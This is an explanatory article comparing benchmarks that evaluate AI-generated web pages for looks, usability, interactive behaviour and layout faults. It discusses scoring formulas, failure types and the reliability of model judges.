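To score aesthetics and usability, one model call lists the page's strengths, another lists its defects, and a third checks both lists against the evidence, picks a base score from 0 to 5 and adjusts it for seven aspects. Compared with asking for a score directly, this procedure lowered the average by 15.5 points out of 100 for aesthetics and 8.5 for usability.

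Because a model may give different scores to the same evidence, the judge runs five times. If the five scores are *q*₁ to *q*₅, the final score *s* is a trimmed mean, which leaves out the highest and the lowest:

*s* = 20 × (*q*₁ + *q*₂ + *q*₃ + *q*₄ + *q*₅ − highest − lowest) / 3

Suppose the judge gives 3.5, 3.5, 4.0, 3.0 and 1.0. Dropping the highest and lowest scores leaves three that average about 3.33. Multiplying by 20 converts the 0–5 scale to 0–100, so the final score is 66.7. An ordinary mean of all five would have given 60, because the 1.0 would have pulled it down.

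For requirement alignment, a judging agent searches the records and gives a yes or no for each criterion. A yes needs evidence from the running page, so a feature that exists only in the code does not count.

### What the 17 models scored

Liu and colleagues had 17 models build an application for every request. They converted each average into a z-score, the number of standard deviations above or below the average of the 17 models. Without the conversion, aesthetics would have dominated the total, because aesthetics scores differed by as much as 26.8 points between models, while the three parts of requirement alignment differed by 7 to 10 points. The overall score is the mean of the z-scores for aesthetics, usability and alignment.

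| Model | Overall rank | Overall | Aesthetics | Usability | Requirement alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1 | +1.33 | +1.43 | +1.76 | +0.79 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2 | +1.08 | +2.24 | +0.85 | +0.14 |
| Kimi K3 | 4 | +0.97 | +0.59 | +1.03 | +1.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8 | +0.47 | +0.73 | +0.23 | +0.45 |
| MiniMax M3 | 17 | −1.42 | −0.32 | −1.44 | −2.49 |

Claude Opus 5 ranked first on usability and overall, GPT-5.6 Sol ranked first on aesthetics but sixth on usability, and Kimi K3 ranked first on requirement alignment. MiniMax M3 came last overall even though its pages looked only slightly worse than average.

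The ranking of the 17 models was similar to Code Arena's, with a rank correlation of 0.890, where 1 would mean an identical order.

Claude Opus 4.8 explored and scored the applications but was also one of the 17 models tested, which could have biased the results. Liu and colleagues therefore rescored everything with Gemini 3.7 Flash, and 130 of the 136 pairs of models stayed in the same order. But average usability rose from 60.1 to 75.7, so the absolute scores depend heavily on the judge. Gemini used the same exploration records, so both sets of scores leave out anything Claude missed while exploring.

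Outsiders cannot repeat the work because Tencent has not released the requests or the code. Two of the models tested are Tencent's own, and they ranked fifth and twelfth.

The raw alignment scores are very different from HTMLBench's results. Claude Opus 4.7 met 93.0% of WebCraftBench's functional criteria but passed only 39.8% of HTMLBench's test cases. The requests are different, and HTMLBench's may be harder, but the size of the gap suggests that the choice of oracle matters a great deal, and that a percentage from one benchmark is hard to interpret without knowing how that benchmark judges pages.

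### When the benchmark and the voters disagreed

To compare the benchmark with human judgement, Liu and colleagues took 200 votes from their internal arena, separate from the 369 requests. Six annotators reviewed every vote and corrected those that looked careless. The benchmark's result matched the human vote in 168 of the 197 usable pairs, or 85.3%. With so few pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between about 80% and 90%.

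In 24 of the 29 disagreements, the two applications' overall scores differed by less than 0.5 on the z-score scale. Agreement was 73.8% for the 65 closest pairs, which differed by less than 0.25, and 98% for the 50 pairs that differed by 0.75 or more.

The benchmark and the human disagreed on only one of those 50 pairs, which compared two Sudoku games. One had a polished, consistent design but crashed when the player started the game. The other looked sparse but worked. The benchmark chose the working game and the human chose the attractive one. Liu and colleagues note that the vote does not show how the person weighed looks against function. The human's choice also survived the annotators' review, so it may not have been a slip. If it wasn't, it is hard to count this case as the benchmark's error, because the game the human chose could not be played.

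### Why looks predict usability for models but not for pages

Liu and colleagues measured the correlation between aesthetics and usability, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The correlation was 0.85 across the 17 models' average scores but only 0.36 across individual applications.

Both figures can be right because averaging reduces the effect of faults in individual applications. A model's average covers 369 applications, so one Sudoku with a broken start button barely changes it. The average mostly reflects the model's general ability, and a stronger model tends to write pages that both look and work better. Within a single application, however, a broken button can ruin the usability score without changing the screenshots.

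A simple calculation shows the effect. Suppose a share *f* of the variation in each score comes from differences between models and the rest from differences between pages by the same model. The correlation across single applications is then roughly:

*f* × 0.85 + (1 − *f*) × *c*

Here *c* is the correlation among pages by the same model. If *f* were 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, *c* would have to be about 0.24 to produce the observed 0.36. Among pages by the same model, a user could then infer very little about usability from looks.

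Looks predict usability better for a model's average than for a single application. If scores follow a bell curve, the better-looking of two items is also the more usable one with probability 1/2 + arcsin(*r*)/π, where *r* is the correlation. That gives about 82% for two models compared on their averages (*r* = 0.85) and about 62% for two single applications (*r* = 0.36), compared with 50% by chance. So someone who chooses a model because its pages usually look good will probably get one whose pages also work well, though GPT-5.6 Sol shows that the match isn't exact. Someone who chooses a single page by its looks should start the game or submit the form before relying on it.

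The 62% is only an estimate, and it applies to two applications picked at random, which usually answer different requests, whereas a person normally chooses between pages for the same request. The scores also contain errors, since a model assigned them, and random errors make a correlation look weaker than it is. The real correlation between looks and usability could therefore be somewhat higher than 0.36.

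A benchmark that relies on screenshots can rank models well and still misjudge many pages. ArtifactsBench's ranking was 94.4% consistent with WebDev Arena's, compared with 69.4% for the script-based Web-Bench, although its judge received screenshots from only three moments of each page.

Other 2026 papers also found pages that look finished but do not work. *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* tested six models on 103 pages with 871 interactive actions, and found a large gap between how closely the pages matched visually and how well they behaved. According to *I-WebGenBench*, which covers 201 scientific applications, models reliably produce pages that compile and look complete but struggle to make the parts respond to one another.

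## Controls that are there but do not work

If a shopping cart should have a Remove button beside each item, the easiest failure to notice is a missing button. A button that does nothing is harder to notice, as is one that removes the wrong item. The hardest to notice is a button that removes the right item but leaves its price in the total.

Someone who knows that a button should be on the page can spot its absence in a screenshot. A tester has to press a button to find that it does nothing, and also has to know what it should do to find that it does the wrong thing. A total that fails to update is the hardest fault to find because the tester has to check a part of the page that the shopper never touched.

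### Ten ways for an interaction to fail

An early study of these failures came from Xiao, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Interaction2Code*. They collected 374 interactions from 127 real webpages. For each interaction, a model received a screenshot from before the user acted and one from after, and had to write a page that behaved the same way. Four doctoral students with front-end experience compared the results with the originals and identified ten types of failure:

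| Case | Type of failure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Absent | Control missing | The page has no chat button |
| Dead | No interaction | Clicking size "M" changes nothing |
| Wrong control | Function on the wrong element | A click on the wrong element opens the company donation fields |
| Wrong control | Wrong type of control | A price field has become a progress bar |
| Wrong control | Wrong position | A button from the top right corner is below the image |
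| Wrong effect | Effect in the wrong position | A pop-up opens in the centre instead of the lower left |
| Wrong effect | Wrong type of effect | A menu shows plain text instead of options |
| Wrong effect | Effect on the wrong element | A "dark" button blackens one block instead of the background |
| Wrong effect | Partial implementation | The user can select a button but not unselect it |
| Wrong effect | Wrong function | A date button opens a box that only displays dates |

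The most common failures were no interaction, partial implementation, a missing control and the wrong function. The students counted an interaction as usable only if it behaved exactly like the original. Fewer than 10% of interactions were usable when the control was missing, did nothing or had the wrong function.

The study also had an automatic measure, the implement rate, which counted an interaction as implemented if a browser automation tool could detect its control. A button with the right identifier therefore counted even if it did nothing. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 79% with the basic prompt, but the human judgements are better evidence of whether the pages worked.

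When the prompt listed the ten failures as mistakes to avoid, GPT-4o's implement rate rose from 76% to 84% on a held-out third of the data. The rate for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the smallest model in the study, fell from 47% to 38%. These models are now old, but the classification of failures is still useful.

None of the ten types specifically covers stale information elsewhere on the page. Partial implementation comes closest, but its example is about the button itself.

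More recent work suggests that behaviour is still harder for models than appearance. *Video2Code* (2026) tested models on rebuilding webpages from screen recordings. The researchers inspected 220 failures by hand and attributed 64.1% to errors in event binding (connecting a control to the code it should run) or interaction logic. The typical page had a plausible control that did the wrong thing.

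### Placing a control and making it work

*VISTA* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) scored the position and behaviour of each control separately. It gave 14 coding systems the designs and written requirements for ten web applications, including a recruitment site and a music streaming service. People had marked 3,253 interactive components on the designs and recorded what each should do. After a system had built an application, a script looked for each important control and operated it.

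Each control received a localisation score *L* for matching the design and a behaviour score *B* for responding correctly, both from 0 to 1. The joint score for an application is the average of *L* × *B* over its controls, so a correctly placed button that does nothing scores zero.

Thirteen of the 14 systems scored lower on behaviour than on localisation, with averages of 0.543 and 0.642. GPT-6 Astra was the best at placing controls, with a localisation score of 0.756, but its behaviour score of 0.505 ranked tenth. Grok 4.6 had the best behaviour score, 0.664, and the best joint score, 0.553. Behaviour and localisation use different rules for partial credit, so the gap between the two scores does not measure how many controls fail to work.

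In a separate audit of 12 of the systems, 90.1% of the web applications had at least one control that did not respond. The average behaviour score is better evidence that the problem is widespread, because an application with many components is likely to have at least one failure even if failures are rare. The ten designs average about 325 marked components each, and if each component had an independent 1% chance of not responding, about 96% of applications would have at least one unresponsive component.

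A control that does not respond to a test may still work for a person, since browser agents sometimes fail to operate working controls. In *When Interfaces Speak* (2026), a simulated user operated interfaces that four models had generated for 300 tasks. Of the 800 sessions that failed, 416 ended without a valid interaction. The researchers caution that this number records where a session stopped, and that the cause could be the interface or the simulator. In a sample of the records, they traced some failures to the generated code, including controls whose accessible name or label did not support the action the simulator attempted.

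One early failure can also cause many later ones, so *Benchmarking Multimodal LLMs on Code Generation for Complex Interactive Webpages* analyses which action fails first on each page. Clicks account for the largest share of first failures, as expected, since most steps are clicks. But typing and scrolling also cause some, and a test that only clicks would miss them.

### WebRISE: a map of what the page should do

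VISTA's tests check a control's own response, such as whether a switch changes position or a dialog opens. They would not normally detect an out-of-date total elsewhere on the page. *WebRISE* (Meng, Suo and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark designed around that problem.

Each task starts from a list of requirements based on material from people working in industry. Explicit requirements are functions the user asks for, such as filtering a list. Implicit requirements are functions a finished product should have even if the user doesn't ask for them, such as returning to the first page of results when the filter changes.

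The researchers turn the requirements into a graph. Each node is a state, meaning a stable condition of the page that a user could observe, such as "one item ticked, total showing its price". Each link is a transition, which takes the page from one state to another when the user does something. A transition has six parts:

- the starting state
- the state the page should reach
- the user's goal, in ordinary language
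- any conditions that must hold beforehand
- checks on the DOM
- checks on what the user can see

The graph does not specify a layout, button wording or click sequence, so the same graph can be used to evaluate very different pages. To confirm that a graph is usable, the researchers generate a reference page from the full requirements and keep the task only if the page, graph and evaluator work together reliably.

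To test a transition, the software restores the starting state by replaying actions that succeeded earlier. It takes a screenshot, and a browser agent tries to achieve the goal while the software logs DOM changes. After a short wait, the software takes a second screenshot. GPT-5-mini then judges the DOM checks from the log and the visual checks from the two screenshots.

One kind of DOM check tests whether something was true at any moment during the interaction, which can catch a "Saving" message that appears for half a second. The other tests whether something is true at the end, such as a button being disabled. The visual checks cover results a user would see, such as a list in a new order.

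A transition passes only if the software can restore the starting state, the agent completes the action and every check succeeds. If the software cannot restore the starting state, the transition is skipped. If the agent cannot complete the action, the transition is marked blocked, and if a check fails, the transition fails. A check does not pass if the judge is uncertain about it.

### Transition validity and requirement coverage

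The two main scores come from the same test results. Transition validity, *T*, is the percentage of a task's transitions that pass:

*T* = 100 × (transitions passed) / (all transitions)

Requirement coverage, *R*, is the percentage of requirements that the page fully satisfies. Each requirement is linked to one or more checks, and sat(*r*) is 1 if every check linked to requirement *r* passes and 0 otherwise. For *n* requirements:

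*R* = 100 × [sat(1) + sat(2) + … + sat(*n*)] / *n*

Meng and colleagues calculate *R* for explicit requirements, for implicit requirements, and for both together. They average each score over tasks, so every task counts equally, no matter how many transitions it has.

In WebRISE's shopping-cart case, the agent unticks the only ticked item in the cart. The totals should drop to zero and the checkout button should become unavailable. On the faulty page the tick disappears, but the old price stays and the shopper can still press the checkout button. A test that looked only at the checkbox would pass this page, but WebRISE's DOM and visual checks both failed it.

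For example, a cart task might have five transitions (tick an item, untick it, change the quantity, apply a voucher, remove an item) and four requirements. The explicit requirements are that the shopper can choose items and that vouchers reduce the price. The implicit ones are that the totals follow the selection and that checkout is unavailable when nothing is selected. If only the untick transition fails, *T* is 4/5, or 80%. Both implicit requirements also fail, so *R* is 50%, provided each requirement is linked only to its own checks.

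Skipped transitions can lower *T* sharply. Tasks have 12.4 transitions on average, and if an Add button is dead, the software must skip every transition that starts with an item in the cart. Meng and colleagues label skipped transitions separately so that a developer can trace them to the original fault, but the formula still counts each one as not passed. The graph-building instructions reduce the problem by telling the model to start independent features from the same state instead of chaining them.

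### What the models got wrong

The benchmark has 442 tasks, each available with five kinds of input: plain text, text with a layout outline in Markdown, a sketch, a screenshot or a video. Meng and colleagues tested 14 models, the newest from the first half of 2026. GPT-5.5 did best. Its best result came with video, where it passed 65.6% of transitions and satisfied 66.3% of requirements. Newer models may well do better.

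Visual quality was a poor guide to behaviour, as WebCraftBench also found for individual applications. With Markdown input, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored 80.8 out of 100 for visual quality but passed only 15.5% of transitions, while GPT-5.5 scored 83.3 and passed 64.4%. A script that crashes on loading could produce such a pattern, because the HTML and CSS would still draw a tidy page while most of its controls did nothing.

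Models did worse on requirements that nobody had stated. These are the averages across the 14 models, in per cent:

| Input | Transitions passed | Explicit requirements met | Implicit requirements met |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 46.0 | 56.4 | 43.0 |
| Markdown | 50.8 | 61.1 | 47.6 |
| Sketch | 48.8 | 60.1 | 45.4 |
| Screenshot | 53.6 | 62.8 | 50.8 |
| Video | 54.8 | 61.3 | 53.6 |

Giving models a video narrowed the gap between their scores on explicit and implicit requirements from 13.5 points to 7.7. Meng and colleagues take this as a sign that demonstrations help models recover behaviour that the text leaves out. But each video shows a chain of transitions from the same graph that is later used to score the page, so the video shows the model some of the "implicit" requirements.

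It is also debatable whether a page should lose points for missing something the user never mentioned. Most people would agree that a cart should not charge for unticked items, but other expectations depend on local habits. The researchers note that most of their contributors come from one region, whose product conventions influenced what counts as expected behaviour.

Meng and colleagues also sorted the failed transitions of GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 by cause. State and logic errors were the largest group for both models, ahead of missing controls and actions that had no effect. In one case, a student leaves the waiting list for a course, but the next student doesn't move up from number 2 to number 1. In another, cropping an image undoes the user's earlier rotation. A page can have every control the user needs and still fail in this way. Missing controls and missing feedback made up a larger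 share of the failures on the 50 hardest tasks than on the 50 easiest.

The evaluator also makes mistakes. On 300 sampled interactions, its verdicts matched the majority of human annotators 84% of the time, while two human annotators matched each other 88% of the time. Differences of a point or two between models therefore mean little. The evaluator does not pass checks it is uncertain about, so the absolute scores may be slightly too low.

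### Planting 25 faults

To test how well the graph method finds faults, Meng and colleagues planted 25 state-related defects in pages that had passed validation. They compared it with WebGen-Bench's checklist, which uses YES, NO or PARTIAL answers. The graph method detected 16 defects. The checklist detected 8 when either NO or PARTIAL counted as a detection, and 1 when only NO counted.

In 13 of the 25 cases, every checklist answer was YES but the graph revealed the defect. On one page, a user could spin a prize wheel several times and each spin looked successful, but the page kept a record of only the latest prize. On another, editing one saved link silently corrupted the addresses of the others. A poll confirmed the user's vote without increasing the count. All three pages would probably pass a checklist on whether the spin, edit or vote succeeded.

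The graph found 16 faults and the broad checklist found 8. The checklist missed 13 of the graph's 16, so the two methods shared only 3, and the checklist must have found 5 that the graph missed. Together they found 21 of the 25 faults, so someone who wanted to find as many as possible would use both.

Twenty-five defects are too few to measure either method precisely. A standard calculation puts the graph's plausible detection rate for defects like these between 45% and 80%, and the broad checklist's between 17% and 52%. The graph caught 13 defects that the broad checklist missed, and the checklist caught 5 that the graph missed. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 10% of the time, so the evidence that the graph is better is suggestive but not strong. The graph's 16-to-1 advantage over the strict checklist is too large for chance to explain.

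The researchers planted state errors, the kind of fault their graph was designed to find, so the result is weak evidence of how the methods compare on dead or missing buttons. A separate test compared two models as judges on 100 pairs of good and faulty pages. The graph method detected 95 of the faults with GPT-5-mini and 97 with GPT-5.4. The lower detection rate of 64% in the first test suggests that its 25 state defects were unusually hard to find.

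### A product card that leads nowhere

Some faults appear when a user moves between pages. *State-Aware Generation of Deployable Websites from Visual Prototypes and Requirements* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a shop with a product list and a detail page for each product. A model builds the pages to match their designs, but clicking a product card does nothing or opens the wrong page.

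If clicking a card does not open the right detail page, screenshots of the two pages can still look right, because nothing is wrong with either page on its own. Unit tests could miss the fault too, if one checks that the card shows the right price and another checks that the detail page loads its data. An end-to-end test that clicks the card and checks what opens would find it.

Pan and colleagues measure these faults with what they call the correspondence break rate. For each test case, they ask whether the agent could find and operate the control that starts the task. The rate is the share of those cases that then fail:

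break rate = (cases started but failed) / (cases started)

They ran the measure on *Vision2Web*, a benchmark of 193 website-building tasks with 1,255 test cases. They tested the coding agent Claude Code and their own system, VisStateCoder, which, before writing any code, records which element starts each workflow and which page should open. Both systems used the same five underlying models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

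On the interactive front-end tasks, the break rate was 53.6% for Claude Code and 22.2% for VisStateCoder. On full websites with a server behind them, it was 69.3% and 44.4%. The paper also gives the share of cases that the agent could start at all, and the two numbers together divide the test cases into three groups:

| System and task | Could not start | Started but failed | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
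| Claude Code, interactive front end | 41% | 31% | 27% |
| VisStateCoder, interactive front end | 14% | 19% | 67% |
| Claude Code, full website | 69% | 21% | 9% |
| VisStateCoder, full website | 24% | 34% | 42% |

On full websites, more cases started and then failed with VisStateCoder than with Claude Code, because far more of VisStateCoder's cases started. A better system can therefore have more of these hidden failures but fewer failures overall.

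The comparison has several weaknesses. Claude Code ran on models from other companies through a translation layer, which may have lowered its scores. Each configuration ran only once. The break rate also includes server faults, and an early failure can affect later test cases because they share a browser session.

VisStateCoder's own checks compare the pages with the designs but never click through a workflow, so they cannot find a card that does nothing when clicked. Pan and colleagues rely instead on linking each element to the right task during planning. In a hand-checked sample, workflows with the right link passed 56.2% of their test cases, compared with 4.7% where the link was wrong or missing. Some of that gap may exist because workflows that were hard to link were also hard to build.

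Even a test that clicks the card can misjudge the result. Guo and colleagues compared their automated checks with human judgement on 24 controls. A check for a change in the page's address agreed with people 50% of the time. Some sites show a new page without changing the address, while others change the address but show a generic fallback page. A check for the expected change in content agreed with people 88% of the time.

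### Keyboard focus and forms

A control can work with a mouse but fail with a keyboard, and a test that uses only a mouse would miss the fault. People who cannot use a mouse press Tab to move from one control to the next, and the control that receives their keystrokes is said to have focus. If a pop-up window opens but the focus stays on the page behind it, the user may press Tab through dozens of links hidden behind the pop-up before reaching it.

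Google's Chrome team found that handling keyboard focus was one of the largest accessibility gaps in its tests of coding agents. *Top 10 things AI gets wrong in web development* (Chrome for Developers, November 2026) lists common mistakes. Agents fail to move the focus into a newly opened view, or to return it to the original button afterwards. They make every button in a toolbar a separate Tab stop, so keyboard users have to step through them all. They also write their own scripts to keep the focus inside a pop-up, instead of using the browser's built-in dialog or marking the background with the `inert` attribute, which stops users from reaching it.

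According to Chrome for Developers, models get many of the basics of forms right but often make mistakes with validation errors, format hints, and autofill.

Meng and colleagues found that pages from GPT-5.5 handled invalid input properly in 91.8% of 1,058 checks. But text fields had the expected limits, such as a maximum length or a mark that the field is required, in only 2.9% of 2,956 checks. That figure probably overstates the problem, because a page can enforce the same limits in JavaScript. The pages had protection against repeated clicks, which can stop a shopper from placing an order twice, in only 1.8% of 273 checks.

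Across all the practices the Chrome team tests, which also include performance and security, agents passed an average of 52% of checks unaided. They passed 91% with Google's Modern Web Guidance, a set of instructions that coding agents can look up while they work.

Google Chrome's *Modern Web Guidance*, the project's own description from May 2026, explains how Google tests its guidance for agents. An agent attempts each task with and without the guidance. The tasks are realistic requests that avoid naming the relevant browser feature. Playwright scripts open both results in a browser and check their behaviour, styles and accessibility states. Google confirms beforehand that each script passes a model solution and fails a deliberately bad page. Google wrote both the guidance and the checks, and it based the checks on the guidance.

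The test is carefully built, but the comparison is not independent, because the team revises the guides to maximise the difference between the two scores and says it removes advice that models already follow. Both practices tend to keep the unaided score low and the improvement large. In May, Claude Opus 4.7 passed between 51% and 54% of the checks unaided, close to November's 52% average for frontier agents. This doesn't show that models stopped improving, since the set of checks may have changed.

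Some checks test whether the agent used the recommended technique, so a custom script that traps the focus correctly could fail them and still serve a keyboard user well. The 52% figure therefore doesn't mean that about half of the controls on AI-written pages are broken. The experiment does show that agents given expert instructions follow many more of them than agents that did not receive them.

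An outside test of the May preview was less encouraging. In *Maybe Don't Rely on Google's "Modern Web Guidance"*, Roselli ran a prompt that Google had chosen to showcase the product, asking for a set of panels that open and close, and found accessibility errors within moments. An accessibility expert who advises Google on the project replied that the guidance already covered the first two errors, but that the agent had not picked up the relevant part. Although Roselli tried only one prompt, on an early version, his result shows that an agent can make errors the guidance covers because it did not load the relevant instructions.

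## Layout faults: overlap, overflow and misplacement

The cart drawer's covered Remove button and cut-off total are layout faults. Researchers have described several other kinds and different ways to detect them.

### Seven visual defects

WebCompass inserts seven kinds of visual defect into working pages and tests whether models can repair them. A script can check for most of these defects using each element's bounding box, the smallest rectangle that contains it, which the browser provides. The table gives Lei and colleagues' definition of each defect, a measurement that reveals it, and an ordinary design that would produce the same measurement.

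| Defect | What goes wrong | What reveals it on the rendered page | Harmless case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | One element covers another because the stacking order is wrong | The browser reports a different element at the centre of the covered one | An open menu |
| Crowding | The space between elements has shrunk or vanished | Small gaps between neighbouring boxes | A dense table of figures |
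| Text overlap | Text spills out of its container onto nearby content | The text's box intersects its neighbour's box | A caption over a photograph |
| Misalignment | An element sits off the line that its neighbours share | Edges or centres that differ by a few pixels | A staggered grid |
| Poor contrast | The text colour is too close to the background | A low ratio between the brightness of the two | A greyed-out button |
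| Overflow | Content is too big for its fixed-size container | The content is wider or taller than the visible part of the container | A scrolling list |
| Distorted size | An element has extreme or distorted dimensions | An unusual width, height or ratio between them | A full-width banner |

Contrast is the only one of the seven that does not depend on position or size. The usual formula gives each colour a brightness from 0 to 1, adds 0.05 to both, and divides the larger by the smaller. The main accessibility standard for web pages requires a ratio of at least 4.5 for ordinary text. Light grey text (#999999) on white has a ratio of about 2.8, so it fails. A text-only check can calculate the ratio when the code sets both colours, but not when the text lies over a photograph.

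Each of these measurements can flag a harmless layout, so a tool also needs evidence that the designer did not intend the result. Researchers have looked for this evidence by comparing the page with itself at other window widths and with a reference design.

### Pages that break at certain widths

Most modern pages are responsive, so they rearrange themselves to fit the window. Three boxes that sit side by side on a desktop monitor might stack on a phone. In *Automated Layout Failure Detection for Responsive Web Pages without an Explicit Oracle*, Walsh, Kapfhammer and McMinn (2017) tested ReDeCheck, a tool that finds layout faults by comparing a responsive page's layouts at different window widths.

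ReDeCheck opens the page at widths from 320 to 1,400 pixels, in steps of 60 and at every width where the stylesheet switches rules. If the arrangement differs between two neighbouring widths, the tool searches between them for the exact pixel where it changes. It then looks for five types of failure:

- **Element collision:** two elements overlap at one width but not at a slightly larger one.
- **Element protrusion:** an element sticks out of a container that it fits inside at a larger width.
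- **Viewport protrusion:** an element sticks out of the window.
- **Wrapping:** an item drops out of its row onto a new line.
- **Small-range layout:** an arrangement exists for only a few pixels of width, often because two sets of style rules apply at once.

The method assumes that intentional overlaps usually appear at every width. It therefore passes a caption that always covers a photograph but flags a search box that covers a button only below 700 pixels. It also misses a button that is covered by mistake at every width.

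ReDeCheck found 33 distinct failures on 16 of the 26 live pages it tested. Some made controls unusable. On PDFescape, a site for editing documents, the navigation links overflowed their container in narrow windows, and the container hid the overflow, so users could not click them. On Cloudconvert, the menu covered the company's logo at a single window width.

Of the tool's 328 reports, 48 were wrong and 83 described invisible overlaps, such as those between two transparent margins. Many of the rest were duplicates. Walsh and colleagues calculated that a developer would have to look at about four widths for each real failure.

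Walsh and colleagues checked the same pages by hand at the preset widths of five popular tools, and each tool's presets missed between 19% and 34% of the 33 failures. The comparison slightly favours ReDeCheck, which had found all 33, but the check by hand found no others. A benchmark that opens each page at one, two or three widths can miss failures in the same way.

ReDeCheck could detect the cart drawer's cut-off total, because the line fits at desktop width but sticks out of the window at 360 pixels. However, ReDeCheck loads a page without clicking anything, so the drawer would have to be open from the start.

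In *Automatic detection of potential layout faults following changes to responsive web pages*, Walsh, McMinn and Kapfhammer (2015) used a page's previous version as the reference for finding layout faults. Their method needed that reference, and it found 91% of the faults they had inserted into five real sites.

### Measuring the distance from a design

*Design2Code* (Si, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) set the pattern for benchmarks that compare a model's copy of a design with the original. It gave models screenshots of 484 real webpages to reproduce in code, then compared a screenshot of each result with the original.

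Their software finds the blocks of text in both screenshots and pairs them up by wording. It then calculates five scores:

- **Block match** is the area of all the paired blocks, counted in both pages, divided by the area of all blocks in both pages. Missing and invented blocks lower it.
- **Text similarity** is twice the number of shared characters divided by the total number of characters. "Pay" against "Pay now" scores 2 × 3 / (3 + 7) = 0.6.
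- **Position similarity** is 1 − max(|*x*₁ − *x*₂|, |*y*₁ − *y*₂|), where the coordinates are the centres of the two blocks as fractions of the page's width and height.
- **Colour similarity** compares the text colours with a formula called CIEDE2000, which estimates how different two colours look to a person.
- **CLIP similarity** compares the whole pictures. CLIP is a model trained on images and their captions, and it turns each picture into a list of numbers that represents its content. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists.

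SSIM, the structural similarity index, is another common measure for whole pictures, and compares their brightness, contrast and structure. *UICopilot* (2025), which presents a system for turning designs into code, uses both SSIM and CLIP.

CLIP similarity can be high even when the layout is mostly wrong. In the 2024 results, GPT-4o scored 93.0 out of 100 on block match and 90.4 on CLIP. Idefics2-8B, a small open model, scored 12.3 on block match when revising its own work, but 78.4 on CLIP.

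### A high score with a covered button

Suppose a checkout page measures 1,000 by 1,000 pixels and has four blocks of text. The heading covers 40,000 square pixels, the product description 120,000, the order summary 35,000 and the Pay button 5,000. A model copies the page perfectly, except that an empty white strip covers the Pay button.

Three blocks match, with a total area of 195,000 in each page, and the button has no partner:

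block match = (195,000 + 195,000) / (195,000 + 195,000 + 5,000) = 98.7%

Text, position and colour similarity are all 100%, because Design2Code averages them over the paired blocks only. CLIP similarity would probably barely change. Design2Code's version of CLIP takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, so a button of 125 by 40 pixels shrinks to about 28 by 9. The software also paints over any text first. The copy therefore scores almost perfectly even though shoppers cannot pay.

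If the strip were transparent, like the layer in the cart drawer, the two screenshots would be identical and all five scores would be 100%. An ordinary Playwright click on the button would fail in both cases.

The scores hide the fault because they weight blocks either by area or equally, and the Pay button is small and only one of four blocks. Neither weighting reflects how much the shopper needs the button.

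### Matching controls one by one

VISTA compares individual controls with the design, so a small button counts as much as a large one.

To calculate a control's localisation score, Guo and colleagues first correct for differences that affect the whole page. If a taller header pushes everything down by 80 pixels, the software uses a few easily recognised elements to estimate the shift and adjusts the expected positions. It then calculates the overlap between the expected box and the real one, which is the area they share divided by the area that either covers:

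| Match between the expected and real control | Localisation score |
|---|---|
| Overlap of at least 0.30 | 1.00 |
| Overlap of at least 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Centres within 150 pixels | 0.30 |
| Centres within 600 pixels | 0.15 |
| Only the wording is similar | 0.10 |
| No match | 0 |

A Pay button of 125 by 40 pixels that sits 20 pixels too low has an overlap of 2,500 / 7,500, or 0.33, with its correct position, and gets full marks. It gets 0.60 if it is 30 pixels too low and 0.30 if it is 100 pixels too low. On the 1,000-pixel checkout page, Design2Code's position score for the 100-pixel error would be 0.90, and the average over four blocks would still be 97.5% if the other three were placed correctly.

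VISTA's behaviour checks do not always use a page as a person would. A text field passes if it accepts a value that a script inserts, so it could pass even if a transparent panel over it blocked a person's clicks.

In VISTA's first results, from May 2026, the systems again ranked differently on looks and behaviour. Of four coding systems, GPT-5.5 scored highest on localisation (0.602) and CLIP similarity (0.853) but lowest on behaviour (0.283). Claude Opus scored highest on behaviour (0.336), with a CLIP similarity of 0.764. Guo and colleagues warn that CLIP cannot verify spacing or the exact placement of controls, and they use it only as a supplement.

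### From one page to a full site

*Vision2Web* measures how well coding agents follow a design as tasks grow larger. It has 193 tasks in three levels. In 100 of them, the agent reproduces one static page for desktop, tablet and phone. In another 66 it builds an interactive site with several pages, and in the other 27 a full website with a server behind it. An agent judge runs the 1,255 test cases, which are all in the two harder levels.

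A vision model, Gemini 3 Pro, scores each page's appearance by dividing the page into functional blocks, such as a header or a product list, and giving each block 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. A block can score 0.75 only if any misalignment is under 2 pixels, and a missing block scores 0. The page's score is the average of its blocks, so on a page of twelve, one block scoring 0 instead of 1 lowers the result by about 8 points out of 100.

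These are the visual scores of four models, all running in OpenHands, an open-source harness (the software around a model that feeds it observations and carries out its actions):

| Model | Static page, desktop | Static page, phone | Interactive site | Full website |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63.3 | 48.3 | 29.7 | 11.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 58.9 | 47.7 | 46.5 | 38.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 51.9 | 44.4 | 32.4 | 15.7 |
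| GPT-5 | 49.0 | 40.5 | 23.9 | 18.3 |

Of the four models, Gemini 3 Pro did best on static desktop pages and worst on full websites, so a single-page benchmark would have been a poor guide to choosing a model for a whole site. All four did worse on phone layouts than on desktop ones. These models date from 2025, and newer ones probably score higher.

Scores fall on full websites partly because some sites fail to start, which is not a layout fault. Only 77.8% of Gemini's full websites started successfully. If the rest scored zero, the ones that started averaged about 15, still far below Gemini's score for a static page. The researchers found that agents usually reproduced the home page reasonably well, but later pages had missing or misaligned parts and broken links.

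Gemini 3 Pro was both the visual judge and one of the models tested, which may have helped it. The researchers compared the judge's rankings with people's on 100 designs and found an average rank correlation of 0.66, while people's rankings correlated with each other at 0.78. The judge is therefore useful for large differences like those in the table, but less so for gaps of two or three points.

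### WebCompass: building, editing and repairing

WebCompass has 326 tasks to build a new site, 600 to change an existing one and 600 to repair one. For the repair tasks, Lei and colleagues started with 50 well-made pages and extended each into a multi-page version. A model then inserted faults from the list of 11 types, which includes the seven visual defects.

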